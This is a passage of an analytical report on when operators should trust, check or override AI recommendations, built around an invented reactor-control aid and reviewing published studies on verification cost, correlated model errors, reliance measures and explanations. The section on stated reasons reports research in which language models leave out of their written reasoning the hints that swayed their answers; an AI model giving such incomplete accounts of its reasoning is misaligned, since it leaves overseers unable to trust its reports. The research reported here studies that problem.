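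*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) gives a rule with two thresholds that accounts for both accepting wrong advice and overriding correct advice. The operator accepts advice without checking if it is very likely to be right, rejects it without checking if it is very likely to be wrong, and checks everything in between. The rule assumes the check is always right. If a check costs €5, accepting wrong advice costs €1,000 and overriding correct advice costs €400, the operator should accept unchecked only above a 99.5% probability of being right, and reject unchecked only below 1.25%. All three types of advice from the aid are well above the lower threshold, so the operator should not reject any whole type unchecked when a €5 check is available.

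The 90% is probably the least certain number in the calculation. It must be the chance that the check finds an error when the aid has made one, which can be much lower than the check's overall accuracy. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models a verifier that errs in 2% of ordinary cases, but in up to 100% of cases where it shares a failure with the AI systems it checks. If half of the type A errors came from a blocked pipe that caused false readings on both sensors, the 90% would fall to 45% and the break-even loss would double. When there isn't time for every check and all checks take equally long, the paper's rule is to do those with the largest expected gain first.

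*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) drops the assumption made so far that a check has a fixed length, and lets the worker choose how long to keep looking. In one example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and an error that gets through takes up 600 minutes later. Checking then saves time overall whenever the AI is wrong more than about 0.85% of the time. Above that rate, a more accurate AI saves checking time but doesn't reduce the share of errors that get through, because a worker who minimises total time checks less. Quicker checks do reduce that share. If that is roughly right, a plant that wants fewer mistakes may do better to put the second sensor's reading next to the recommendation than to buy a slightly better model.

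Lijo's model also implies that excessive trust wastes more time than excessive suspicion. In the same example, and with an AI that is wrong often enough, a worker who thinks it errs a tenth as often as it does appears to save 12 minutes per task but loses 33.5 once the extra errors are counted, while one who thinks it errs ten times as often as it does loses about 7. Lijo tested part of this, without human participants, on an AI reviewer that checked figures in short business briefs. When told that the drafts contained errors a tenth as often as they did, the reviewer let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when told the true rate.

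A plant may want to stop checking type A recommendations once the aid has improved. With a €1,000 loss, that makes sense only if the error rate is below about 0.56%. By Lijo's formula, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 540 consecutive error-free checked recommendations, or more than 22 shifts.

### Whether cheaper checks change what people do

People are more likely to check an AI's recommendation when checking takes less effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. When the mazes were easy, participants followed wrong answers equally often with and without an explanation. When the mazes were hard, explanations reduced overreliance, because checking the explanation was much less work than solving the maze. Explanations that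 were easier to check reduced it further, and so did a larger reward for being right. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is partly a choice about effort, and that explanations failed to reduce it in earlier studies because checking them was about as hard as doing the task.

But people can check answers faster and still accept too many of them. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants judged AI answers, 70% of which were correct. Some had only the full source document, some also got relevant passages from it, and some got an AI-written explanation. Both the passages and the explanations saved time, but people with explanations accepted clearly more than 70% of the answers, while people with passages accepted somewhat fewer. This may be because the passages, unlike the explanations, were evidence from outside the AI.

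Some people don't check even when checking is easy. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. Participants could look anything up, and a browser extension recorded whether they did. Some always checked and others never did, depending mainly on how much they already trusted chatbots and hardly at all on the answer itself. The pay was only 10 pence per question, so these habits may be weaker in a control room. Still, they are a reason not to leave the choice to each operator, because those who always check will waste time on €200 problems and those who never check will miss €1,000 ones.

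Telling operators which type each recommendation is may help. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed experiments on how people handle wrong answers from AI. General warnings that the AI can make mistakes had weak and mixed effects. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising. In one study, they helped people find errors in three kinds of task.

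### What to do when no check is possible

For type C the plant needs something to replace the check.

| Substitute | In the invented plant | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Independent second method | A heat-balance calculation from separate sensors | It must fail in different cases and finish in time |
| Staged or reversible action | Cut the feed by a third, watch the temperature, then decide on the rest | The small step must be enough to keep the reactor safe meanwhile |
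| Delay | Turn on extra cooling first, then look for evidence | Waiting must be safe |
| Confinement | The aid may affect the feed only within fixed limits, and a separate system shuts the reactor down if it overheats | The shutdown system must work without the aid |
| No AI for this task | Operators use temperature alarms and a written procedure | The alarms must be good enough alone |

The choice depends mostly on which mistake is worse. A needless feed cut loses some production, while ignoring a correct warning could destroy the reactor. Operators can therefore reasonably follow this advice without a check, and the plant should focus on making a needless cut easy to reverse. If the aid recommended increasing the feed to a hot reactor, following wrong advice would be the worse mistake, so nobody should follow it unchecked. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*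 (2026) argues similarly that when company executives cannot examine the grounds for a recommendation, making the commitment smaller or easier to undo may be more defensible than producing more documents about it.

Confinement limits the damage from errors that nobody notices. Bye's example is a machine-learning controller that controlled the level in a tank at a chemical plant where a conventional controller could not be used. To use something like it in a nuclear plant, engineers would have to answer three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. If the controller has few inputs and outputs, they can answer the first two by testing it thoroughly for that one job. Back-up safety systems limit the consequences. The safety case may then rest on those conventional systems rather than on the AI.

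A diagnostic aid is harder to confine than a tank controller because its advice goes to a person who can operate most of the plant. The limits must therefore cover both the software and what the operator may do on unchecked advice. Confinement can also weaken unintentionally. Bye mentions AI tools that search old incident reports for engineers who have plenty of time. If someone connects such a tool to the control room for live advice, it becomes part of the control loop and needs the same scrutiny as any other source of advice there.

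Removing the AI gives up its correct warnings along with the wrong ones. This is worth doing if alarms would give nearly all of the correct warnings anyway, or if one wrong recommendation could cause harm that no back-up system would contain.

### Why a second AI is a weak check

A second AI model is not a fully independent check, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one set, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also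 found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

A majority vote among models does not reliably identify the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer.

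Suppose the plant buys a second model that also gets 83% of type C decisions right, and that each decision is whether or not to cut the feed. If the two models' errors were independent, 4% of the recommendations they agreed on would be wrong. If the second model were wrong in half of the cases where the first one is, about 10% would be. That is better than the 17% error rate of one model alone, but an operator who sees two systems agree may well be more confident than a 10% error rate justifies.

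Adding a review by a different model can still help. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 AI-written pieces (code, tutorials and presentation scripts). Two reviews by the model that wrote the pieces found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model plus one by another company's model found 56.7%, which still left more than four in ten undetected. This mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the other company's strongest model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from combining models.

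All of these results come from language models working on text. Two diagnostic models trained on the same plant's records could easily share gaps too. For example, both might fail to recognize a fault that has never occurred there. A heat-balance calculation is a better second method for the reactor because it relies on physics rather than those records, although a faulty sensor could still cause errors in both the calculation and the models.

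### Whether someone who cannot check should approve

Many organisations require a person to approve AI recommendations even when that person has no way to check them. Bye gives the main safety argument for keeping people involved, which is that safety-related operations will always need them because some design assumptions will turn out to be false and unforeseen events will keep happening.

The other argument is about accountability. Blanchard and colleagues describe a case in which Air Canada told a tribunal that its chatbot was a separate entity, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for the chatbot's misleading information. Courts in several countries have also punished lawyers who filed documents citing cases that an AI had made up. Those lawyers could have looked the cases up, whereas an operator with a type C recommendation has nothing to look up, so the comparison supports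 holding the plant responsible more than the operator.

Critics reply that such approval gives only the appearance of control. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a column from the Financial Times, points out that AI can shorten decisions to seconds and that people trust machines even after a warning. In an experiment at Volvo, almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object. The column uses the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a whole system fails, as the front of a car takes the force of a crash.

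Groups representing healthcare providers raised a similar worry when the FDA asked in August 2026 for comments on regulating medical devices that use generative AI. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the groups said developers should be responsible for the devices' safety and performance because they are best equipped to evaluate them.

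Bye's argument is convincing, but it supports having someone who watches the process and can step in, rather than someone who approves every recommendation. According to *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, accountability also requires more than a signature, because the person who authorises an action must know about the relevant uncertainty and have a real opportunity to change, limit or refuse the action.

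Approval of type C recommendations is useful mainly when the operator has information the aid lacks. For example, replacing the reactor's temperature sensor may make the readings jump, and the aid may then recommend a feed cut. An operator who knows about the work has a good reason to refuse. If operators never have such information, approval catches no errors and uses up part of the minute or two available. The plant should then either let a confined system cut the feed automatically or stop using the aid for that decision. In either case, the manager who chose the arrangement should answer for it, not whoever was on shift.

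## Setting rules for reliance from measured accuracy

An operator who receives a type C recommendation cannot tell whether it is right, but the plant can measure how often recommendations of that type are right. The operator can then act on that rate instead of guessing about each recommendation. Someone other than the operator has to do the counting, because one person sees about four type C recommendations per shift and seldom learns how they turned out.

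Accuracy is hard to measure for type C, because once the feed is cut, it is hard to tell whether the reactor needed it. The plant could run the aid for some weeks without showing operators its recommendations, while they work from their alarms as before. Engineers could then compare the recommendations with what the operators did. The plant could also test the aid on recordings of past temperature rises, or use a simulator to estimate what the reactor would have done without the cut. All of these methods can mislead. For instance, past rises in which nobody cut the feed were probably the milder ones.

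### One rule for each class

The overall figure of 95% is a poor basis for a rule because type C makes up 10% of the recommendations but 34% of the errors (0.68 of the two per shift). Overall accuracy can also rise while accuracy on type C, the advice that nobody can check, falls. Suppose a new version of the aid raises type A accuracy from 98% to 99.5% and lowers type C accuracy from 83% to 78%. Overall accuracy then rises from 95% to 95.4%.

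In *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) recommend explicit thresholds for when people defer to an AI and when they override it. The written rules in the invented plant might be these.

| Class of case | Measured accuracy | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| A, where an error would cost little | 98% | Follow |
| A, all other equipment | 98% | Check the second sensor first |
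| B, engineer available or the matter can wait | 93% | Check first |
| B, no engineer and no time | 93% | Fallback |
| C, advice to cut the feed | 83% | Follow, starting with a cut of one third, unless a listed exception applies |
| C, advice to raise the feed | 83% | Fallback: hold the feed steady and use the written procedure |
| Any type, in conditions nobody has measured | Unknown | Check if possible, otherwise fallback |

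The two type C rows have the same accuracy but opposite rules, because a needless cut in feed does little harm and a needless increase could be disastrous. The true accuracy may also differ between the two, even though both are listed at 83%. If the aid seldom recommends raising the feed, the plant may have almost no data on that advice.

Operators must be able to tell which class a recommendation belongs to when it arrives. "Advice given within a day of a sensor replacement" is a usable class. "Advice based on a faulty sensor" is not, even though such advice deserves distrust, because nobody knows at the time which advice that is. Narrower classes allow better rules, but each contains fewer cases, so the plant needs longer to measure its accuracy.

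### How much evidence a rule needs

If the aid's true error rate for one type of recommendation is *p*, the chance that *n* recommendations of that type are all right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* recommendations with no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. For small error rates this is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Showing an error rate below 1% therefore takes about 300 error-free cases. At the plant's rates, collecting 300 cases takes 12.5 shifts for type A, 25 for type B and 75 for type C.

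A single error in the run raises the 3 to about 4.7, so one error in 300 cases shows only that the error rate is below about 1.6%. A plant that restarts the count after each error will eventually get 300 clean cases from almost any aid. A good aid that errs in 0.5% of cases has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 without a mistake, so failing the test doesn't show that an aid is bad.

Type C advice is far below that standard, and for now the plant needs to know how precise the 83% estimate is. If it is based on 17 errors in 100 cases, which take 25 shifts to collect, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 26%. A rule that makes sense only if the rate is exactly 17% is therefore not robust enough to write down.

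This method is impractical for demonstrating very low error rates. Showing the one-in-a-million failure rate that Bye mentioned for nuclear plants would take 3 million error-free cases, which the plant would need about a century to collect at 40 recommendations per shift and two shifts a day.

The arithmetic also requires the cases to be independent. If one drifting sensor leads to 30 correct recommendations in an afternoon, they provide little more evidence of accuracy than a single correct recommendation would.

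### When the figure no longer applies

An accuracy estimate describes one version of a model, under certain conditions, on certain cases. If any of these changes, the plant can no longer rely on the estimate.

A model update is the clearest example, since the new version may fail where the old one succeeded. At two 12-hour shifts a day, 75 shifts take more than five weeks, so a supplier that updates the model every month will replace each version before the plant has seen 300 type C cases. The plant can test a new version faster by running it on recorded cases whose answers it knows, provided that the supplier did not train the model on them. It can also refuse updates until it has tested them.

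Conditions can change while the software stays the same. The National Academies report mentions *concept drift*, in which current situations differ from those for which the AI was trained. A new raw material or a fresh catalyst could cause such drift in the reactor. The screen may show no sign of the change, so the plant should list in advance the events that suspend a rule.

An accuracy figure can be wrong from the start if the test cases are unrepresentative. Suppose the supplier tests the aid on equal numbers of runaway reactions and harmless temperature rises. The aid recommends a feed cut in 95% of the runaways and 5% of the harmless rises, so 95% of its recommendations to cut are right. If only one rise in ten in the plant is a runaway, the same aid is right in only 68% of its recommendations to cut, because harmless rises are more common there than in the test. A buyer should ask what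 mixture of cases was used to calculate an accuracy figure.

### When overriding improves accuracy

Most rules leave the operator free to refuse advice. Whether refusals help depends on how accurate the aid is. Let *a* be the share of advice that is correct. The operator overrides a share *w* of the wrong advice and finds the right answer in a share *r* of those overrides. The operator also overrides a share *c* of the correct advice, and each of those overrides turns a right decision into a wrong one. Overriding then gains (1 − *a*) × *w* × *r* and loses *a* × *c*, so it raises accuracy only if

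(*w* × *r*) ÷ *c* > *a* ÷ (1 − *a*)

For type C the right-hand side is 0.83 ÷ 0.17, or about 4.9, so operators must be almost five times as likely to correct a wrong recommendation as to reject a correct one. The figure is about 13 for type B and 49 for type A. Overriding type A advice without looking at the second sensor is therefore nearly always a mistake.

If the only choice is whether to cut the feed, anyone who rejects wrong advice automatically does the right thing, and *r* is 1. An operator who catches half of the wrong type C advice can then reject up to about 10% of the correct advice without doing worse overall. With more than two options, *r* can be much lower. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles with a 30-second limit, people who rejected a wrong answer found the right one only about 31% of the time. At that rate, the operator could reject only about 3% of the correct advice without doing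 worse overall.

The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad. If ignoring a correct warning is ten times as bad as making a needless cut, the 4.9 becomes 49, and an operator needs a very good reason to refuse.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive an equivalent condition called Human Correction. In cases where the final decision sides with the person against the AI, the AI must be wrong more often than right. They prove that if the AI is more accurate than the person, and the final decision always follows the two when they agree, the pair is more accurate than either alone if and only if this condition holds.

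They also give counts from seven clinical studies, five of which used a simulated AI. Clinicians made a yes-or-no judgement, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The last two columns, calculated from those counts, compare the ratio (*w* × *r*) ÷ *c* that the clinicians achieved with the ratio they needed.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | Ratio achieved | Ratio needed |
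|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| ECG | 59% | 70% | 66% | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Spinal X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Endoscopy, small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 6.1 | 4.0 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 7.6 | 2.7 |

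In the bleeding study, the AI was right 83% of the time, about as often as the invented aid is on type C. Clinicians overrode 49% of its wrong answers, but also 16% of its correct ones. As a result, they were right 78% of the time, less often than if they had accepted every answer.

In the studies behind the four failures, clinicians lost more by keeping their own wrong judgements than by accepting wrong advice from the AI. Clinicians whose first judgement was right kept it against wrong advice 85% to 91% of the time, but those whose first judgement was wrong switched to correct advice only 16% to 41% of the time. These counts, from Campagner and colleagues, suggest nearly the opposite of their own explanation for the failures, a "dominance trap" in which a strong AI erodes people's willingness to correct it.

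Campagner and colleagues use the psychologist Paul Meehl's term "broken leg" for cases in which a person rightly corrects a formula. For example, a formula may predict well whether someone will go to the cinema tonight, but not if that person has just broken a leg. The exceptions listed in the plant's rules should be facts of this kind, such as work on the reactor's temperature sensor within the past day. The plant should not list "the advice looks wrong" as an exception unless it has measured how often operators who think so are right.

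### Measuring reliance

To know whether its rules work, the plant needs to measure *appropriate reliance*, which in the simplest sense means accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments, 10 of which used this definition. However, it also counts cases where an operator already had the right answer before seeing the same answer on the screen, and so did not rely on the aid.

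Another 10 studies used two measures that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023. Both count only cases in which the person initially disagrees with the AI and one of the two is right. The table compares these measures with older ones, using the definitions in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023).

| Measure | Definition | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Share of all decisions that match the AI's | Whether the AI was right |
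| Switch fraction | Share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer | Whether the AI was right |
| Accuracy with initial disagreement | Share of initial disagreements that end in a correct decision | Which kind of mistake people make |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Of cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched | How people handle wrong advice |
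| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Of cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person did not switch | How people handle correct advice |

Someone who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of zero, and someone who never follows it has the reverse, so neither figure means much alone. Reporting both can show effects that a single score would miss. *Explain To Decide* (2023) describes an experiment in which explanations affected RAIR but had no significant effect on RSR.

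An agreement rate cannot replace these measures, because two operators with the same rate can differ in accuracy. For example, two operators might each receive 100 type C recommendations and accept 83. If the first rejects exactly the 17 wrong ones, that operator is right every time. If the second rejects 17 at random, that operator is right about 72% of the time, which is worse than accepting everything.

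A trust questionnaire is an even less direct measure of reliance, because trust is only one influence on it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists others, including the wish to save time, avoid risks or explore what a system can do. Raees and Papangelis add that people may report high trust in a system simply because it tends to agree with them. Questionnaires can still help explain a pattern of behaviour once the plant has measured it.

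RAIR and RSR can be calculated only if the operator commits to an answer before seeing the advice, as participants did in 20 of the 22 studies. An operator with only a minute or two to save a reactor can't do that, so the plant would have to measure type C reliance in a simulator. Both measures also leave out cases in which the person and the AI are both wrong, which made up 13% of the decisions in the colorectal study. Only a fallback or an independent instrument would have helped in those cases.

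Higher RAIR and RSR scores do not guarantee a better result. In the bleeding study, RAIR was 37% and RSR was 85%, but the clinicians did not beat the AI. The clinicians in the colitis study did beat it, with lower scores of 34% and 78%. The difference comes from how often the clinicians and the AI were each right when they initially disagreed. In the bleeding study, the AI was right in about two thirds of these cases, so keeping a first judgement was usually a mistake. In the colitis study, the clinicians were right slightly more often than the AI.

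RSR can also conflict with the plant's own rules. An operator who follows every recommendation to cut the feed, as instructed, has an RSR of zero on that advice. This score is no reason to blame the operator, but it is a reason to question the rule if too many bad cuts get through.

Only 2 of the 22 experiments in this research had participants with relevant expertise, so a plant has no published score to judge its operators against.

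### Human-AI teams against the better of the two alone

On average, experiments do not support a common reason for keeping a person in charge of the final decision, which is that people and AI together do better than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, and measured differences between groups in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*). People with AI did clearly better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23).

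The average combines two opposite results. The combination beat both people and the AI alone where people were better than the AI (0.46), but did worse than the AI alone where the AI was better (−0.54). One set of experiments in the review produced both results with the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time in each task. In sorting images of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, less than the AI by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, which fits the break-even for overriding.

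Those experiments mostly predate today's language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (0.53). In the much smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever was better, people alone or the AI alone (−0.35, or −0.20 without outlying experiments). The two analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement is fairly persuasive.

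Recent clinical studies mostly suggest that clinicians working with AI do not reliably outperform the AI alone. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, reanalysed 8,723 judgements of chest X-rays and possible melanomas in six settings. In all six, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians alone and worse than the AI alone. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, diagnostic accuracy was 75% with ordinary resources, 82% or 85% with an AI partner (depending on who gave an opinion first) and 90% for the AI alone. The difference between the partnership and the AI alone was not statistically significant. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that combinations did not always beat the AI alone, and rated the evidence as highly uncertain.

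There are exceptions in which people and AI do better together than either does alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who made inventory decisions with a language model's advice scored 0.534, compared with 0.484 for the better of the person or the model alone. On a coding benchmark designed for collaboration, which Khosravi and Huo cite, the AI alone passed 0.67% of the tests, people alone passed 18.89%, and the two together passed 31.11%.

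People sometimes miss the gain available from combining their own judgment with an AI's. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), physicians did only modestly better with an AI assistant than without one, and they still scored below the best models alone. They left out many appropriate recommendations that the assistant had given them. Because the physicians and the assistant made different mistakes, adding all of the assistant's recommendations to the physicians' plans would have produced higher scores than either the physicians' own answers or the assistant's.

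These results don't justify running a control room without operators. The comparison with the AI alone matters only where the AI could act alone, and most of the experiments used routine cases with known answers, not the unforeseen events that are the main reason for having operators. An operator with a second sensor also has evidence that a clinician looking at the same image as the AI does not. However, the results do weaken the case for the common practice of letting operators decide freely whether to follow each recommendation. Where the aid is better than the operators, nobody can check its recommendations, and a wrong action is tolerable, operators should follow it by default except in listed circumstances. Where operators are better, for example during start-up, they should decide and treat the aid as a second opinion. *AutoAnalysis* gives some support for this division, since it found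 that teams in which people and AI handled different parts of a task did better than others, but the finding is exploratory and does not show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

To apply this, the plant has to know how well its operators would do alone, which its ordinary records don't show. As Khosravi and Huo point out, once a team is in operation, an organisation sees only the team's results. In the control room, the aid's half of the comparison is easy to get because the log contains every recommendation, but the operators' half requires simulator sessions on recorded cases with the aid switched off. Khosravi and Huo suggest drawing cases for such replays at random, with known probabilities, and using more of the budget on whichever comparison is harder to settle. Random selection matters because engineers would naturally choose the cases they remember, which are those in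 which someone made a dramatic mistake.

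## Choosing what to show with a recommendation

Designers can show operators much more than the recommendation itself. Extra information is useful if it makes operators reject wrong advice more readily than correct advice. If it only changes how often they follow the advice, a written rule could do the same without taking up their time.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) measured these effects separately in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people with some experience of used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1, a language model from OpenAI, had assessed each car three times, once from the photographs, once from the technical data, and once from both together. Every participant saw the overall verdict, which was right for 75% of the cars. Some also saw the two partial verdicts, some saw a written explanation, and some saw both.

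| Display | Correct verdicts followed | Wrong verdicts overridden | Decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| With partial verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63% |
| With an explanation | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| With both | 77% | 35% | 67% |

The richer displays made people follow the AI more often but did not help them tell correct verdicts from wrong ones. Accuracy rose only because the AI was usually right. Even the best group scored below the 75% it would have reached by accepting every verdict.

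Participants overrode 27.7% of correct advice and 38.8% of wrong advice (20.8% and 9.7% of all trials, respectively), so they were about 1.4 times as likely to override advice when it was wrong. By the break-even rule for overrides, this ratio must be at least 3 when advice is 75% accurate. It was no higher than 1.6 with any of the displays.

The partial verdicts changed behaviour only when they agreed with each other. In those cases, showing them raised acceptance of correct overall verdicts from 70.8% to 80.0%, but also cut overrides of wrong ones from 37.5% to 25.0%. Participants treated agreement as proof that the overall verdict was right, although Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that it was right equally often whether or not the parts agreed. The participants were not professionals and never learned whether they had been right, so operators who see outcomes might do better.

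### Stated reasons

A good reason, such as "level reading fell while inflow and outflow stayed equal", shows the operator where to look. But it does not establish that the aid is right, and it may not describe how the aid reached its answer. Reasons also take time to read. If each one takes 15 seconds, reading 40 takes 10 minutes of a shift.

Researchers call a model's written reasoning *faithful* if it describes what actually produced the answer. A common test adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, for example that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the professor. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2025 study by the AI company Anthropic in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often left out what had influenced them. For some types of hint, their reasoning was faithful only 25% of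 the time.

Many newer models write a long chain of "thinking" before the answer, and users may see only the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) compares the two texts. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its thinking texts and in none of its answers. Two other models mentioned it in about 98% of their thinking texts and in 3% and 5% of their answers. These counts are rough because they come from a keyword search, but the gap is so large that this matters little.

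Something similar could happen in the invented plant if a language model wrote the aid's reasons. Suppose a maintenance note from last week reads "exchanger clogged again?" and makes the model more likely to diagnose a clog. The screen might list only temperature trends as reasons. An engineer who found the trends plausible would not know that the diagnosis rested partly on a colleague's guess.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) documents models that justified biased answers after the fact, or took plainly illogical shortcuts, on ordinary questions with no planted hints. Models that think before answering also did both, though less often.

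*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, a 2025 paper, disputes the usual interpretation of the hint tests. It argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that searching for particular words can mislead because a text can mention a hint that didn't influence the answer. This is a fair objection to calling reasoning that omits the hint false, but it doesn't help the operator much, because an incomplete explanation may leave out the part that was wrong.

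### Why people believe good explanations of bad answers

Even if the reasons were faithful, operators would still have to judge whether they were good, and people seem to look at the wrong features. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with AI partners. On some questions, the team gave its own answer, saw two AI systems' answers, confidence figures and explanations, and then decided.

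Gor and colleagues tested how well 57 features of the explanations predicted whether an answer was right and whether players would choose it. How well the explanation showed an understanding of the question predicted correctness with 76% accuracy, and the coherence of its reasoning predicted it with 72%. The players' choices depended more on surface features, such as whether the explanation contained quotations (70%) and how many words it shared with the question (63%). Only one feature, whether the explanation rested on specific evidence, ranked high as a predictor of both correctness and players' choices. A language model had scored understanding and coherence, so players under time pressure may have had no easy way to judge them.

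Language models can produce quotations and familiar words for wrong answers as easily as for right ones. Sánchez considers it plausible that the models' fluent, confident text worsens automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly. There is better evidence that explanations in general can raise trust in wrong answers. In the experiments Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, explanations alone could increase reliance on both correct and incorrect answers.

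This problem is older than today's chatbots. In a 2023 trial with clinicians from 13 US states, biased AI lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Adding explanations that highlighted parts of the patient's chest X-ray did not significantly reduce the harm.

*LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a trade report on a 2026 study, describes an experiment in which radiologists performed best and relied on the AI more appropriately when it showed step-by-step reasoning. Lists of possible diagnoses, a format radiologists know well, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. The steps may have helped because a radiologist can compare each one with the image. An operator can check steps this way only when they refer to readings on the panel.

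### Source evidence

An operator can do an output check with evidence from outside the AI, but not with the AI's reasons alone. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people assess an AI fact-checker's verdicts on eight claims. For each claim, participants could open two evidence documents on the same screen, and could accept the verdict or ask for more research. They accepted 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones.

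That is a much wider gap than in the used-car experiment, where people followed 72% of the correct verdicts and 61% of the wrong ones. The comparison does not prove that the evidence caused the wider gap, because the tasks differ and everyone in the fact-checking experiment had access to the evidence. But participants said they used the evidence more than anything else on the screen, and only three never opened any. In earlier studies that offered links to outside pages, people clicked on them only 10% to 28% of the time. A plant should therefore put the evidence beside the recommendation rather than behind a link.

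People checked less of the evidence when they were given an explanation. Among those who saw no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that saw one. Opening fewer documents did not measurably change how often people accepted wrong verdicts, but it would matter more in a plant where the explanation and the evidence conflicted.

Evidence takes longer to read than a reason does. The fact-checking session took about 30 minutes, or nearly four minutes per claim including the questionnaires. At that rate, reading the evidence for all 40 recommendations would take about two and a half hours of a shift.

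Evidence shown with a recommendation can also mislead, especially if the AI selects it. An aid that has diagnosed a clogged heat exchanger may display only the high product temperature, which a shortage of cooling water would also cause. The plant's engineers should decide which readings appear with each type of advice, including readings that would show the advice is wrong. Numbers need particular care because, when Warren and colleagues withheld the names of sources, some participants treated statistics as a sign that a source was respectable.

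### Confidence figures

A confidence figure takes a second to read and should let the operator judge how likely a particular recommendation is to be right. It is *calibrated* if advice given with 80% confidence is right 80% of the time. To be useful, it must also be higher for correct advice than for wrong advice. If 83% of type C recommendations are right, an aid that displayed 83% beside every one would be perfectly calibrated, but operators would learn nothing they could not read in the rulebook.

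A model's confidence is often hardly higher when it is right than when it is wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found that GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, had similar confidence in its right and wrong answers. Using confidence to decide which questions to give to people raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. Very low confidence was more informative, since the model got only 37.7% right on roughly the eighth of questions where it was least confident.

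In the quiz tournament, an AI's confidence was almost no help in choosing between its answer and the team's when the two differed. One system buzzed in early on a question about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat and answered Willy Wonka with 90% confidence, but the correct answer was Christ. Confidence scores from different systems are also hard to compare, because an answer given with 90% confidence by one may be less likely to be correct than one given with 70% by another.

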